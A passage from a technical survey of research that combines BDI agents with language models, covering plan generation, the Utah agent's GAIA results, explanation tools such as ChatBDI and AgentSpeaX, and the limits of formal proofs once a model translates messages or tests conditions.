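The second call to the model shown in the running example occurred in only eight of the 360 runs, and the agent reached home in none of them. Battistini left these eight runs out of the tables, so the success rates above are slightly too high. One reason second calls were rare is that the environment already offered an action, `getDirectionToMove`, that supplies a random free direction, so the model did not need to invent `random_free_dir`. The paper's experiment was probably similar, since its reference solution consists of three plans and no new goals. It is still not known whether an agent can build up a hierarchy of plans through repeated calls.

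### Evidence from 2026

Newer models would presumably do better on the grid, but nobody seems to have published a repeat of the test. EMAS, a workshop on engineering multi-agent systems, is an obvious place for one, yet none of the 39 papers in its *Programme* for May 2026 is a repeat.

The closest work is by Andrei Ciortea and Stephen Cranefield, who use a language model to revise an agent's existing skills. Their agent wastes energy by heating a room while the window is tilted open. In preliminary experiments, Claude Opus 4.5 assessed an account of what had gone wrong and changed the skills accordingly. In 90% of cases, the agent learned to check the window and close it before heating. In a second scenario, a person had left the window open so that a bird could fly out. When the agent had to correct its behaviour during heating, it learned to respect this wish in only 40% of cases.

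AmI HMAS, another project on the programme, uses language models to write plans for smart homes and stores the plans for reuse. Unlike the Bologna experiment, it tests reuse directly, including the transfer of experience between environments. However, its plans are behaviour trees, so the results might not apply to AgentSpeak.

*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., October 2026) describes a stricter test of generated plans. It gave four language models 50 planning tasks in ordinary English and used a hidden formal model of each task to check whether every action was possible at that point and whether the plan reached the goal. The best combination of model and prompt solved 78% of the solvable tasks when it wrote the whole plan in advance. When the models acted step by step, and one impossible action ended the attempt, the best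 result was 40%.

Ten of the tasks had no solution, and the models recognised this in fewer than 10% of attempts. A plan generator would need to recognise unsolvable tasks much more reliably. If obstacles enclosed home, a model that failed to notice could still write plan 3, and the robot would search forever. The percentages don't apply to the Bologna agent, because in these tests the language model chose every action itself, either all in advance or one at a time. In the Bologna design, the model writes plans with context conditions, and the interpreter chooses among them. The same testing method would work for the Bologna agent if someone wrote a formal model of its surroundings.

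### Plans from temporal logic

With such a model, a developer can also generate BDI plans without a language model. *Generating Plans for Belief-Desire-Intention (BDI) Agents Using Alternating-Time Temporal Logic (ATL)* (Léveillé, 2025) does this with a logic that can express that a group of agents has a strategy for reaching a goal, whatever the other agents do. The developer describes the environment, every action and its effects, and Léveillé's tool, ATLantis, uses a model checker to look for a strategy for each state of knowledge the agent could be in. Each strategy becomes an AgentSpeak plan with that state of knowledge as its context condition. For a treasure hunt with two players on a grid of four rows and three columns, ATLantis produced 11,025 plans for one player in just under five minutes. There are so many because the player can have 15 states of knowledge about each player's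 row and seven about each player's column (15 × 7 × 15 × 7). Léveillé concludes that the plans produce the intended behaviour if the description is correct and the environment is deterministic, so that the same actions in the same state always have the same result. The guarantee is weaker if the model checker finds no strategy that works in every situation the agent considers possible. ATLantis then uses a strategy for a more specific situation, and the agent has to choose again after its next perception. The method doesn't cover new actions or unpredictable events. The Bologna agent needs only a list of names and some English sentences, but it has no guarantee that its plans work.

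### What remains under the programmer's control

Ciatto and colleagues want to add plan generation while preserving the agent's "controllability, predictability, and explainability", but their experiment did not measure any of these three properties. They list "runtime validation and verification mechanisms" for the model's errors as future work in their conclusion.

The programmer still defines the actions, and the interpreter still selects plans by fixed rules. A person can read each new plan once the model has written it, but not before the agent starts, and the same starting point can lead to different plans. With DeepSeek V3, the agent got home in two of five runs of the same task. A proof about the original plan library would also have to cover every plan the model might add.

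Some details of the prototype weaken control further. A new plan replaces an older one with the same trigger and context condition, and Battistini mentions no exception for plans written by a programmer. The prototype also ignores the sources of beliefs when it tests context conditions, so a plan could no longer require a belief to come from the agent's own perception. That requirement is one of AgentSpeak's protections against false messages.

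The prototype has one run-time check, which tracks the steps of each generated plan and removes the plan from the library if a step fails. It does not remove a plan that makes the robot wander aimlessly, because no step fails. Battistini states that a plan whose steps all succeed may still not achieve its goal, "since no verification mechanism is in place".

Ordinary code could enforce the first and fourth constraints before a plan enters the library. To check that the plan achieves its goal, the developers would need a description of what each action does. BDI programs don't contain these descriptions, which is largely why the developers turned to a language model.

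## Running the whole reasoning cycle with a language model

In the Bologna prototype, the language model writes plans, but a BDI interpreter still updates the beliefs and selects plans by fixed rules. *A Self-Aware BDI Agent for LLM-Driven Reasoning* (Lawton, Sacharny and Henderson, 2026) describes an agent from the University of Utah in which the model also does both of these jobs. In its seven-phase cycle, the model extracts beliefs from a user's question, states the goal, picks or writes a plan, carries out the steps and later revises the plan library. Ordinary code stores the beliefs, runs the steps in order and performs some of the checks.

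Lawton and colleagues argue that language models are irrational over long tasks because they contradict themselves, drop commitments and accumulate errors. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time completes 30 steps without an error only about 4% of the time (0.9^30), assuming that errors are independent and nothing corrects them. Lawton and colleagues expect a BDI cycle to supply "structured, persistent, verifiable reasoning", but the cycle can improve on the 4% only if its checks catch wrong steps.

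### From a question to a plan

The paper's running example asks how many thousand hours the marathon runner Eliud Kipchoge would need to run to the Moon at its closest approach if he could keep up his record pace forever. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) reproduces the full wording, which also specifies the minimum perigee (the Moon's smallest distance from Earth) given on Wikipedia and rounding to the nearest 1,000 hours. Running that distance, about 356,400 km, at 20.9 km/h takes roughly 17,050 hours, so the expected answer is 17.

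In the first phase, Perceive, the model produces two kinds of belief and a desire. "Schema beliefs" describe the type of problem, for example "task requires computing a ratio". "Ground beliefs" are named values. Each name should describe the value's role in the calculation, such as `numerator`, so that the agent can later reuse the plan for other questions, such as how many days a snail needs to cross the Sahara. The desire is a sentence stating the goal.

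The second phase, Formalize, turns the desire into an intention with a type, a list of values to find and a condition for success. Here the condition is `ground_belief(final_answer) is known`.

In the third phase, Deliberate, the model receives the intention, the beliefs and the entire plan library in one prompt, and looks for a plan that fits. Lawton and colleagues call this matching by natural language inference, the technique NatBDI uses. But the Utah agent gets a single answer for the whole library, while NatBDI gets a separate answer for every pair of belief and condition, and a developer can look up each of those answers afterwards.

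If no plan fits, the model writes one. This is the paper's plan for the Kipchoge question, slightly shortened:

```
S1  Retrieve Kipchoge marathon pace in km/h       -> denominator
S2  Retrieve Earth-Moon min perigee (Wikipedia)   -> numerator
S3  Compute numerator / denominator               -> raw_result
S4  Round raw_result to nearest 1000 hours        -> rounded_result
S5  Emit FINAL ANSWER: <rounded_result>           -> final_answer
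```

The name after each arrow is the belief the step must create. Each step also has a postcondition, which is a test it must pass afterwards. In this plan, every postcondition is that the named belief "is known".

### Execution and the three tiers

During Execute, the fourth phase, steps S1 and S2 run at the same time, and S3 starts after both finish. Within a step, the model can search the web, run shell commands and read files until it reports that it has finished. For S1, it might return `denominator` with the value 20.9 and the unit km/h.

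The fifth phase, Verify, disregards the model's own report of success and tests the postcondition with the first of three tiers that applies:

- Tier 1 compares the wording of the postcondition with a few known patterns. For `ground_belief(X) is known`, the code looks up whether the belief store contains an entry called X. About 90% of postconditions have a form that Tier 1 can handle.
- Tier 2 has the language model translate the postcondition and the ground beliefs into a program in Prolog, a logic programming language. A Prolog interpreter then evaluates it.
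- Tier 3 gives a language model the postcondition and the agent's current state, and asks for true or false.

After a failed check, the agent returns to the third phase with the beliefs it has collected. Once all the steps are done, Satisfy applies the same tiers to the intention's condition for success. The code also ends the cycle as soon as any step outputs text in the form `FINAL ANSWER: <value>`. The last phase, Review, runs after every three intentions by default. In it, the model reads the records of recent attempts and each plan's success and failure counts, then keeps, revises or removes plans.

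"Self-aware" in the title refers to the prompts, which describe how the program will use the model's output. The prompt for Formalize, for example, describes the three tiers and includes an instruction to produce a condition that Tier 1 can test.

### What the checks let through

Lawton and colleagues prefer Tier 1 because a lookup "costs zero tokens and cannot be hallucinated". That is true of the lookup, but the model supplied the value, and Tier 1 never examines it. Here is how it would judge four possible outcomes of step S1:

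| What the model stores | Right value? | Tier 1 |
|---|---|---|
| `denominator` = 20.9 km/h | yes | pass |
| `denominator` = 1,079,000,000 km/h | no | pass |
| `marathon_pace` = 20.9 km/h | yes | fail |
| nothing | no | fail |

The second row resembles an actual run in which the agent searched for the speed of light instead of Kipchoge's pace and answered 0.0003561723 hours. This is about 1.3 seconds, the Moon's average distance of 384,400 km divided by the speed of light. Tier 1 requires only a belief with the right name, so it could not prevent this error.

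The failure in the third row also occurs in practice. Lawton and colleagues report steps that failed Tier 1 because the model had stored its result under an unexpected name, and plans that halted because later steps were waiting for a belief that never appeared under the right name. They count it as an advantage that the check catches this kind of slip early.

A wrong value can also stay in the store after a plan fails. Suppose S1 stores the speed of light as `denominator`, and S3 then fails for some other reason. `denominator` is still in the store when the agent makes a new plan. If that plan has a step to find the denominator, the step's postcondition is already true before the step begins.

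Tier 2 could test more. For example, a postcondition that `rounded_result` is a multiple of 1,000 would detect a step that didn't round its result. But the agent rarely uses Tier 2, because the prompts steer the model towards conditions for Tier 1. When the agent does use Tier 2, the model often writes Prolog that the interpreter can't evaluate. Even a program that runs correctly shows only that a conclusion follows from the beliefs as the model translated them. For example, the division would still be correct if the model had mistakenly used the speed of light as the denominator.

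A Tier 3 model might well flag a runner's speed of a billion kilometres an hour as impossible. Tier 3 therefore has the best chance of catching this error, but it is the least formal tier, and the agent uses it only for conditions that the first two can't handle.

All three tiers are run-time checks. Lawton and colleagues report no model checking or proofs about the agent, and they don't measure how often the tiers accept wrong results. By "verifiable" they mean that the program tests each step against a condition, and for about nine in ten conditions the test may only be whether an entry exists. Such tests do little to prevent the compounding errors that they give as a reason for the design. If the model gets each of the five steps in the Kipchoge plan right 90% of the time, it gets all five right about 59% of the time. A check for missing beliefs raises that figure only to the extent that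 the errors are missing beliefs.

### A general plan that names Kipchoge

One of the paper's main claims is that the agent's plans are templates for a whole class of questions, whereas NatBDI's were tied to particular tasks. The belief names in the example plan are general, but S1 instructs the model to retrieve Kipchoge's marathon pace and S2 the distance to the Moon. If the agent selected this plan for the question about the snail in the Sahara and followed it literally, it would work out the Moon run again, and every postcondition would still hold.

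Other parts of the example have similar problems. The Perceive phase names two beliefs `target_entity`, although a new belief merged into the store overwrites any existing one with the same name. The intention lists `kipchoge_pace` among the values to find, but no step creates a belief with that name. Step S4 rounds to the nearest 1,000 hours, so S5 would output 17000, which a grader expecting 17 would mark wrong. A developer can find all of these problems by reading, which is a real benefit of explicit plans. The agent's own checks would report none of them, except perhaps the missing name.

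The review phase might repair such plans over time. However, it records whether the intention was satisfied, and in this example any final answer satisfies it. A plan that consistently produces wrong answers could therefore build up a good record unless something outside the agent supplies the correct ones.

### Results on GAIA

Lawton and colleagues tested the agent on GAIA, a benchmark for general AI assistants. Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues (2024) designed its questions to be conceptually simple for people but to require skills such as web browsing, tool use and handling images or files. People answered 92% correctly, and GPT-4 with plugins answered 15%. The questions have short answers that a program can grade, and they come in three levels of difficulty. Lawton and colleagues used the 53 public questions from level 1, the easiest, and ran the agent with Qwen3-8B, a small model.

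| Run | Plans at the start | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation, three rounds | 0 | 7 of 53 (13.2%) |
| Single pass, seeded | 52 | 5 of 53 (9.4%) |
| Single pass, not seeded | 0 | 5 of 53 (9.4%) |

In the simulation, a question counted as correct if the agent got it right in any round. After a wrong answer, a language model revised the plan for the next round. The agent answered six questions correctly in the first round, one more in the second and no more in the third. Lawton and colleagues conclude from the extra question that iterative self-correction is effective. But a second attempt sometimes succeeds by luck, and the first round and the unseeded single pass also differed by one question, even though both began with an empty library.

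For the seeded run, the agent started with the 52 plans from the simulation. It got no more answers right, though Lawton and colleagues found that its reasoning had improved. On the Kipchoge question it now looked up his pace and the Moon's minimum distance, and arrived at 16.95 instead of 17. That is much better than the travel time of light, and exact scoring hides the difference. (S4's postcondition, that a `rounded_result` exists, is just as true of 16.95.)

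But the library came from the same 53 questions, so the agent was following a plan written for the question it was answering. This shows that stored plans can be reused, but not whether they transfer to new questions. Lawton and colleagues attribute the unchanged score to too little overlap between the plans and the types of question, which would be surprising if the plans were as general as intended. A library of 52 plans from 53 questions also suggests that few questions shared a plan.

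They call the results preliminary and blame most failures on tools. Web searches returned wrong or irrelevant information, and the agent often searched the web when the answer was in an attached file. They therefore think the score doesn't measure BDI as a cognitive model. If so, it isn't evidence for BDI either. The agent answered five of 53 questions correctly, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 4% to 20% for its accuracy.

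The paper has no baseline without the BDI cycle, so its results can't show whether the cycle helped Qwen3-8B, hurt it or made no difference. Older scores are a poor substitute. *MMAC-Copilot* (2024) lists level-1 scores of 9.68% for GPT-4 alone and 30.3% for GPT-4 with plugins, but these are on GAIA's private test questions. A proper baseline would give the same model the same tools in a simpler loop. *KAIJU* (2026) makes this kind of comparison between another agent that runs its steps as a dependency graph and ReAct, a simpler loop in which a model alternates between reasoning and acting. On 42 level-1 questions, the graph agent scored 21.4% and ReAct 19.0%, a difference of one question. On the 19 hardest questions, the graph agent answered four correctly and ReAct answered none.

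The Utah cycle may reduce a small model's accuracy. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran five recent models on the same 53 questions with three scaffolds, the programs that organise a model's calls and tools. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest of the five, scored 22.6% when it had to write a complete plan before using any tools, and 45.9% with the same tools and a scaffold that reviewed progress along the way. The Utah agent also plans before it uses tools, though it can replan after a failed check.

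Stronger models were less sensitive to the choice of scaffold at this level. GPT-5.5 scored 81% with plain ReAct and 85% with a plan written in advance, which shows that a strong model needs no BDI cycle for tasks this short. On the harder questions of level 2, however, Claude Opus 4.7 did up to 28 percentage points better with a structured scaffold than with ReAct, after Starace excluded attempts interrupted by a software fault. Part of this gap may come from the tools, which differed for ReAct. Lawton and colleagues say that structured architectures are "essential" as models grow, because irrationality over long tasks is not a matter of scale.

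Lawton and colleagues plan three experiments to isolate their contributions. All three keep the BDI cycle, so none tests what the cycle itself contributes. Adding Qwen3-8B in a ReAct loop, without the BDI cycle, should take little extra work because they built their test program to run any agent on the same questions.

### Prompts with BDI headings

In the Utah agent, a program enforces the order of the phases. Other work uses beliefs, desires and intentions only to organise what a language model reads and writes. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (Agiollo and Omicini, 2025) surveys the field and includes agents whose designers never mention BDI, provided that their parts can be mapped onto it at least partially. A text describing the agent's situation then counts as a set of beliefs. This mapping is useful for comparing designs, but the text still lacks the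 fixed effect on plan selection that an entry in Jason's belief base has.

BDIPrompting, an early example, structures a prompt around the BDI categories to get GPT-4 to propose services on its own initiative and give reasons for them. Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2023) describe it in *A Structured Prompting based on Belief-Desire-Intention Model*, a three-page conference paper that reports preliminary experiments. GPT-4 produces both the plan and the rationale, without a BDI interpreter.

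Two Japanese projects apply the idea to Werewolf, a game of deception in which villagers try to identify and vote out a hidden werewolf. The game suits BDI terms because players have to keep track of who claims what, and whom to believe. According to Harada and Kano's *Intent-driven AIWolf Agents with Hierarchical BDI Model and Personality* (2025), Gondo and colleagues (2024) wrote BDI logic into the prompts and tested the model's reasoning in five-player matches, measuring how often agents won and how often they voted against werewolves. The word "verification" in the title of the 2024 paper refers to this experimental test. The language model reads the logic as notation, and Harada and Kano mention neither a BDI interpreter nor a prover that draws conclusions from the formulas.

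Harada and Kano go further in their own agent, which has one layer of beliefs and desires for long-term strategy and another, with intentions, for the next remark. Some steps use ordinary code, which, for example, chooses the recent remark to answer by a fixed order of priority, starting with those addressed to the agent by name. But GPT-4o writes the desires and intentions, and no interpreter matches plans to events.

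The baseline was a GPT-4o agent with a single prompt. The BDI agent reportedly seemed 14.1% more human-like, with GPT-5 as the judge. But the BDI agent also had a personality model and a bank of standard tactics, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain is due to the BDI structure.

### The BDI Ontology

In computer science, an ontology is a formal vocabulary that defines kinds of things and the relations between them. *The Belief-Desire-Intention Ontology for modelling mental reality and agency* (Zuppiroli, Longo and colleagues, 2025) defines 22 classes, such as Belief, Plan and Justification, and 71 relations. For example, a belief can motivate a desire, and an intention can fulfil one. A program can query a record of an agent's reasoning written in this vocabulary, for instance to find the belief that motivated a given desire.

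GPT-4o attempted a set of small problems with and without the ontology in its prompt, as a test of whether the vocabulary helps a language model. In two of nine reasoning tests, the version with the ontology found inconsistencies that the other missed, and the results were the same in the other seven. One test asked whether three errands fitted their locations. Both versions objected to checking into a hotel while at home, but only the version with the ontology also objected to buying water filters at work. That second objection is debatable, since someone could order the filters online from work.

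Zuppiroli and colleagues call the experiment a proof of feasibility and acknowledge that it doesn't separate the effect of the ontology from that of the prompt's wording. They deliberately left out of the ontology any rule against conflicting intentions, so that an agent can hold such intentions before it commits to one. The language model or another reasoner therefore has to detect the conflict from the context.

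A BDI interpreter runs in the paper's other application, SEMAS, but not in the GPT-4o tests. SEMAS is a platform that executes rules with a triggering belief, a set of conditions and a list of actions, much like AgentSpeak plans. In a case study, SEMAS agents took beliefs about Italian researchers from a database of about 100,000 statements and used rules to look for advantageous affiliations. Zuppiroli and colleagues mention no language model in that study, so their paper covers a language model that writes BDI statements and an interpreter that acts on such statements, but in separate experiments.

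## What the authors mean by explainable

Researchers who combine BDI agents with language models often describe the result as explainable, transparent or scrutable. These words can refer to three claims, each of which needs its own evidence: that a person can read the agent's state, that an explanation reports what actually caused an action, or that an explanation helps its reader.

Suppose the beer robot refuses to bring a beer and its owner wants to know why. Anyone with access to the running program can open the belief base and find `limit_passed`. A developer can establish that the state is readable just by displaying it in a form that people understand. But the belief base may also contain the time, the robot's position and the number of bottles in the fridge, and nothing in it marks which entry led to the refusal. Dennis and Oren write in *Explaining BDI agent behaviour through dialogue*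 that the root cause of a BDI agent's action is often difficult to understand. They propose a dialogue in which two participants gradually reveal their records of the events, beliefs and plans behind an action, until they find where the records diverge.

If the robot answers "because you have reached your limit", the answer is faithful only if that belief led it to refuse. One can check this against a record of the run. A stronger test is to remove the belief, repeat the run with everything else unchanged, and see whether the robot brings the beer.

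Testing whether an explanation helps requires giving people a task, such as predicting what the robot will do next or finding a fault in its plans. Asking people whether they like the explanation is easier, but they may like one that is false.

### What users can ask in ChatBDI

Gatti and colleagues present ChatBDI partly as a tool for explaining agents, and demonstrate three kinds of question on the domestic robot. If the user asks which agents are in the system, the interpreter agent ChatBDInt answers directly. If the user asks one agent what it can do, that agent replies with the triggers of its plans, repeating a trigger when several plans share it. If the user asks how the robot handles an event such as `has(owner,beer)`, the user receives a description of the relevant plans.

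To answer a question about an event, ChatBDInt sends the agent an `askHow` message. The agent's interpreter looks up the plan and returns it without using a language model, so ChatBDInt receives exactly what the agent would execute. ChatBDInt then asks the language model to describe the plan, and the user reads that description.

Even a perfect description would explain only how the agent handles this kind of event, because it comes from the plan library and doesn't refer to any particular run. If the robot has just refused its owner a beer, the owner would learn that the robot has certain plans, but not which one it used or which belief made that plan apply.

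The lookup can also omit a plan the owner would want to hear about. In the current version of the domestic robot, the refusal plan has the trigger `-!has(owner,beer)`, where the minus sign means that the plan handles the failure of the goal. A query for `+!has(owner,beer)` would not match this trigger, so the user might have to ask about the failure separately.

### How a paraphrase can lose a condition

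The following plan and its paraphrase are invented. A household robot has this plan for opening the front door:

```
+!open(front_door) : visitor(P) & known(P) & not night
    <- unlock(front_door); greet(P).
```

ChatBDInt retrieves the plan correctly, and the language model describes it as "When a visitor I know is at the door, I unlock it and greet them." The description is fluent and mostly right, but it omits the condition `not night`, so the owner now expects the robot to let a friend in at midnight. When the robot leaves the friend outside, the owner will probably suspect a fault, although the robot followed its plan.

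The opposite mistake would be more dangerous. If the programmer had forgotten the condition `known(P)`, the model might still include it in the description, because a sensible robot would check who is at the door. The owner would then think the robot was safe, even though it unlocks the door for anyone.

A description can also mention every condition and still mislead. "When it isn't night" seems a fair translation of `not night`, but a robot whose clock has failed never receives the belief `night`, so it will open the door at any hour. The beer robot likewise keeps serving when its counter breaks.

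Gatti and colleagues did not measure how often such errors occur. Their experiments cover only the translation of users' sentences into messages. For explanations, they provide screenshots of a few chosen conversations from the domestic robot and the auction, which show that the functions run but can't establish an error rate. They also write that the chat helps developers trace behaviour more intuitively than Jason's Sniffer, an existing tool for viewing messages, but they don't report having developers compare the two.

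The faithfulness of these descriptions would be fairly easy to measure, because each one can be compared with the retrieved plan. A person could list the plan's trigger, conditions and steps, then mark what the description omits, changes or adds. In the meantime, ChatBDI could display the plan next to its description, which would help developers but not users who can't read AgentSpeak.

### From logs to narratives

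*A multi-level explainability framework for engineering and understanding BDI agents* (Yan, Burattini and colleagues, 2025) describes an extension of the Jason interpreter that logs events such as a new belief, a selected plan or a failed action. Each type of event has a sentence template with gaps for the details, so code can turn the log into a readable "narrative" without a language model. An explanation of an event consists of the earlier events in the narrative that caused it. yan-elena's logging version of the domestic robot uses this framework.

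The framework has three levels: implementation for programmers, design for software architects, and domain for end users. At each level, an explanation function maps an event to the events that explain it. At the design level, for example, an intention explains the actions it contains, and a goal explains the intentions that serve it. Yan and colleagues require the levels to agree. If a goal explains an action at the design level, the log entries behind that goal must also help explain the log entries behind the action.

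Here is the design-level narrative when the owner has reached the limit, slightly reworded:

```
New goal adopted: has(owner, beer)
Goal cannot be accomplished: no applicable plan
New intention int-62 manages the failure, using plan p__3
Action executed: send the owner a message about the limit
```

If an architect asks why the robot sent the message, the tool answers that the robot had created intention `int-62` for the goal `has(owner, beer)`, using the plan `p__3`. This matches what the interpreter did but doesn't explain why `p__3` applied, so the architect still has to look up the plan's context condition. A domain-level answer would be that the request exceeded the daily limit, which is what an owner would want to know. The prototype lacks this level because somebody first has to decide which patterns of events mean "refused because of the limit". In a short paper with the same title,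 Yan, Burattini and colleagues (2026) still leave the domain level for future work.

The tool looks more useful for programmers. In one example, Yan and colleagues deleted the line that records a delivery of beer, so the robot kept ordering more. The console output showed a second delivery but not the reason for it. The narrative showed that the robot had selected the plan with the condition `not available(beer,fridge)`, which points to the missing belief.

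In another example, they deleted the step that opens the fridge. The narrative then showed that `get(beer)` had failed, but not that the door was closed, because the log covers only the agent, not its surroundings. Users also can't ask why the robot did *not* do something. Yan and colleagues chose these faults themselves and have not yet tested whether the tool helps other people find faults.

### AgentSpeaX: a formal definition of "why"

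Winikoff, Daoui and colleagues, in *AgentSpeaX*, define precisely what an explanation of an AgentSpeak agent's action must contain. Their central function is:

```
Explain*(ag, tr(ag), x, t)
```

Here `ag` is the agent, `x` is a step it performed at time `t`, and `tr(ag)` is a record of its beliefs, plans and steps, each with a time. The function returns the set of all factors that explain the step. There are three kinds:

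| Factor | When the explanation includes it |
|---|---|
| Desire `D:(G, t)` | The agent was following a plan for the goal G, and `x` belongs to that plan or to a plan for one of its subgoals |
| Belief `B:(C, t)` | C is a condition that allowed the plan or the step, or the failed condition of an alternative plan |
| Valuing `V:(P1<P2, t)` | Both plans applied, and the agent preferred P2 |

The times are an addition to an earlier version of the theory, and the faulty two-step beer plan shows why they are useful. Suppose the robot selects the plan at time 1, receives the belief `limit_passed` at time 2, and hands over the beer anyway. Applied to the last step, the definition gives:

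```
D:(has(owner,beer), 1)
B:(not limit_passed, 1)
```

The robot acted at time 2 on a condition it had last tested at time 1. Without the times, the explanation would suggest that the limit had not been passed when the owner got the beer.

AgentSpeaX also adds two speech acts to KQML, `AskWhy` and `TellWhy`. A sender uses `AskWhy` to ask an agent why it performed a step at a certain time, and the agent returns the factors in a `TellWhy` message. The sender can name an alternative, as in "why did you refuse instead of bringing the beer?", and the answer then contains only the factors that distinguish the step from the alternative.

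Winikoff and colleagues write that their assumptions may add unnecessary factors to an explanation but never incorrect ones. They give no proof of this. One assumption is that each step occurs in at most one plan that the agent has carried out, because otherwise the rules could attribute the step to the wrong goal. The domestic robot violates this assumption because going to the fridge is a step in both the plan for bringing beer and the plan for ordering more. Its programmer would have to give the two steps different names.

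A proof might also have exposed a gap in the rule for preconditions. To keep explanations short, the published procedure removes any part of a precondition that earlier steps have already established. Suppose a robot can enter a room if the door is open or if it has a key, and it has just opened the door. The procedure removes "the door is open" but keeps "the robot has a key", so the explanation includes the belief that the robot has a key even if it has none. This contradicts the claim that no factor is ever incorrect. A simple repair is to drop the whole precondition when earlier steps already satisfy one of the alternatives.

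Winikoff and colleagues implemented the rules in Prolog and tried them on a cleaning robot. When they asked why the robot had picked up garbage at time 2, the output included eight factors. One was that there had been no garbage at time 1, so the robot had moved on to the next place. For this test, they translated the robot's record into Prolog by hand. Software that records Jason runs already exists, but they had not yet written the code to convert those records automatically.

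### Traceability and ordinary language

Winikoff and colleagues argue that using language models for planning or reasoning may make an agent's behaviour harder to trace, because generated plans "lack stable symbolic structure". They cite the Bologna plan generator and NatBDI, and name ChatBDI as an example of the trend.

A record of the Bologna agent can show when the interpreter selected a generated plan and which conditions held, but not why the model wrote that plan. In NatBDI, the record would end with the model's judgement that a belief satisfied a condition. ChatBDI's agents select their plans without the model, so their reasoning remains traceable, but the model's wording could make an explanation of it inaccurate.

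An owner who can't program, though, needs an answer in ordinary language. One factor in the cleaning robot's explanation reads `ccond not(garbage(r1))@1`, which is exact but useless to most people. Gatti, Mascardi and Ferrando, who built ChatBDI, also co-wrote *AgentSpeaX*, and the group plans to join the two systems so that AgentSpeaX computes the factors and ChatBDI turns them into sentences. When users asked why an agent acted, the language model would then start from the agent's actual reasons. It could still omit or change one of them, so the wording would need the same test as the descriptions of plans. Sentence templates like those of Yan and colleagues avoid this risk but sound stiffer.

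### Which explanations people prefer

Winikoff and Sidorenko (2023), in *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour*, asked 74 people to compare explanations from an imaginary phone assistant called SAM. SAM has bought its user a bus ticket home, although the user normally walks or cycles. The participants ranked five explanations with different combinations of beliefs ("a bicycle was not available"), desires, valuings ("the bus is faster than walking") and links, which connect an action to a later one that it makes possible:

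| Contents of the explanation | Preference |
|---|---|
| Beliefs and valuings | highest |
| All four kinds | middle |
| Valuings only | middle |
| Beliefs only | lowest |
| Beliefs and desires | lowest |

Including a valuing in an explanation multiplied the odds that people would prefer it by about eleven. Beliefs and desires had much smaller positive effects. Links had a negative effect, but only the longest explanation contained one, so people may have disliked its length instead. The shortest explanations were not the most popular either, which is evidence against giving a single belief or desire as the reason, as earlier systems did.

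This result is awkward for Jason agents because Jason, by default, takes the first applicable plan in the program, so its record contains no preference unless the programmer adds one. A language model could easily invent a preference, for example that the robot went to the fridge first because it was quicker, and readers might like that explanation better. Winikoff and Sidorenko tested fixed texts, not paraphrases by a language model, so their survey can't show whether people would notice an invented preference.

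People also don't always prefer the explanations that increase their trust most. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) compares full explanations with contrastive ones, which answer "why did you do this instead of that?". In the paper's example, an agent fetches its own staff card to get coffee from the kitchen. The full explanation has six factors, while the explanation of why it didn't use a colleague's card has two: the agent had its own card and preferred to use it.

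In the experiment, 104 people read three scenarios about a robot that makes pancakes and three about a search-and-rescue drone. One group received full explanations, another received contrastive ones, and a third received none. When asked to compare the two types, participants preferred the contrastive explanation in two scenarios and the full one in two others, and the remaining two showed no significant difference. But the group with contrastive explanations trusted both systems more than the group with full ones. On a five-point scale, median trust in the pancake robot was 3.5 with contrastive explanations and 3.0 with full ones, and median trust in the drone was 3.67 and 3.17.

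Neither type of explanation produced significantly more trust than no explanation. In two scenarios, people who had read a full explanation were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who had read none. Winikoff suspects that the full explanations were too long or too complex.

Software generated these explanations, but Winikoff put them into English by hand, so this experiment doesn't test a language model's wording either. It also measured trust and how well people felt they understood the system, not whether they could predict its behaviour. Winikoff counts higher trust as a success because the systems in the scenarios were trustworthy. A good explanation should make people trust a faulty robot less, and testing that would require scenarios in which the robot makes mistakes.

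## What a proof about the symbolic core would still show

A proof shows that the one-step beer robot never brings beer when it believes that its owner has passed the limit. If a developer adds a language model to the robot, what the proof still shows depends on what the model does. The papers on ChatBDI, NatBDI, the Bologna plan generator and the Utah agent don't analyze this, so the four answers below are an analysis of the beer robot, not published results.

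### A language model that translates

A translator like ChatBDI's changes what can reach the robot, but not how the interpreter selects plans. The model checker already covered every combination of the two inputs, the owner's request and the belief about the limit. So if the robot believes the owner has passed the limit, it refuses the request, whether the request came from a button or a mistranslated remark.

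This holds only if the checker tried every message that the translator can send. ChatBDI gives its translator the triggers of all the agent's plans as possible templates, including those that the programmer meant for internal use. Suppose the programmer had split the beer plan in two:

```
+!has(owner,beer) : not limit_passed <- !serve(owner).
+!serve(owner)                       <- bring(beer).
```

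Again assuming that the robot deals with each request within one cycle, the property holds if every request has the form `has(owner,beer)`, because the robot tests the limit before it starts serving. But the vocabulary now includes `serve(owner)`. If the translator turns "Could you serve me a beer?" into an `achieve` message with this content, the robot skips the test and brings beer even when `limit_passed` is in its belief base. A check limited to the two original inputs would not have covered this case.

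The developer therefore needs a complete list of possible messages. This list is short for the helpline agent, which has a fixed set of intents. ChatBDI has infinitely many possible messages because a formula can contain any name or number, though a checker can group values that all the plans treat alike. `tellHow` messages add plans, so a proof about the original program would no longer apply to the one running.

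The developer can include ChatBDI's injected plans in the program to be checked and have AgentSpeak's acceptance function discard every message that is not on the list of allowed messages. Because the function is ordinary code, the proof no longer needs any assumption about what the language model sends.

A false belief can still lead to the outcome the rule was meant to prevent. Suppose the robot works out `limit_passed` from what people in the household tell it about who drank each bottle. The owner says "Two of those were mine and one was Anna's", and the language model swaps the names. The robot then undercounts the owner's beers by one and later serves the owner a beer over the limit. The property still holds, because the robot never believed that the owner had passed the limit.

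The faulty bottle counter caused the same kind of error, but a counter is easier to test than a translator. Dennis and colleagues call the component that turns sensor readings into statements for the agent an "abstraction engine", and they use it to work out which inputs the checker has to supply. They can do this because their engine is a program with readable rules. A language model used in its place has no such rules, and nobody can list all the sentences an owner might say to it.

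### A language model that tests conditions

Now suppose that the robot's beliefs and conditions are English sentences, as in NatBDI, and that a language model judges whether a condition holds. The beer plan requires that "the owner is still under the limit". If the robot believes that "the owner has had too many beers", the model should answer no. But this answer comes from a neural network, not from a logical rule that the checker can follow. A cautious checker has to allow both answers to every test, which means that any plan with a matching trigger can run:

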